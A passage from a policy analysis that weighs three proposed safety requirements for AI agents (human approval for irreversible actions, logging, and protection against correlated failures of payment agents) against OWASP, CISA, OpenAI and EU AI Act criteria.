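Requirement A does well under almost every rule. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's language-model list and works for the security company Exabeam, recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse (Constantin, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, 2026). A fails OpenAI's criteria only because they are meant for catastrophes. A company that used them as its only admission rule would ignore nearly all the accidents its customers are likely to have.

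The results for B depend on whether a rule accepts evidence other than incidents. The strict rule accepts B's implementations as evidence, while CISA's test would also require an incident. OWASP's survey avoids that wait, since practitioners already vote for logging because the data don't capture its value. Hazard analysis also supports B, because an operator who gets no reliable feedback from agents can't know when to suspend them. OWASP adds that good logs without alerts are of little value for detecting incidents. A group that adopted B might therefore also need to require that a person or program monitor the logs.

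C would probably fail OpenAI's measurability criterion because testing a model doesn't show how a network will respond when thousands of copies fail together. It might also fail the severity criterion, because the $10 billion loss in the earlier example is well below the threshold of hundreds of billions, though a long collapse in a large economy could cost far more.

Article 7 isn't in the comparison because it governs which uses of AI the Act's duties cover, and none of the three requirements is a use. The Commission could consider adding payment agents to the high-risk list, and warnings like the one in Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note might count as documented concern. It would first have to fit payments into an area the Act names and consider existing law, including an EU regulation on digital resilience that already makes banks and payment companies manage their dependence on a few technology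 suppliers. Even if it added payment agents, the duties would fall mainly on the makers and users of each system, and every agent could comply while the network remained vulnerable to all of them failing at once.

C's supporters could strengthen the case for it without waiting for a collapse. A convincing simulation of a shared-model failure would justify the label "feasible", and a failure that operators deliberately caused on a realistic test network would justify "demonstrated". If the same test included a safeguard that kept payments moving, C would also have its first serious implementation evidence, and the strict rule would admit C.
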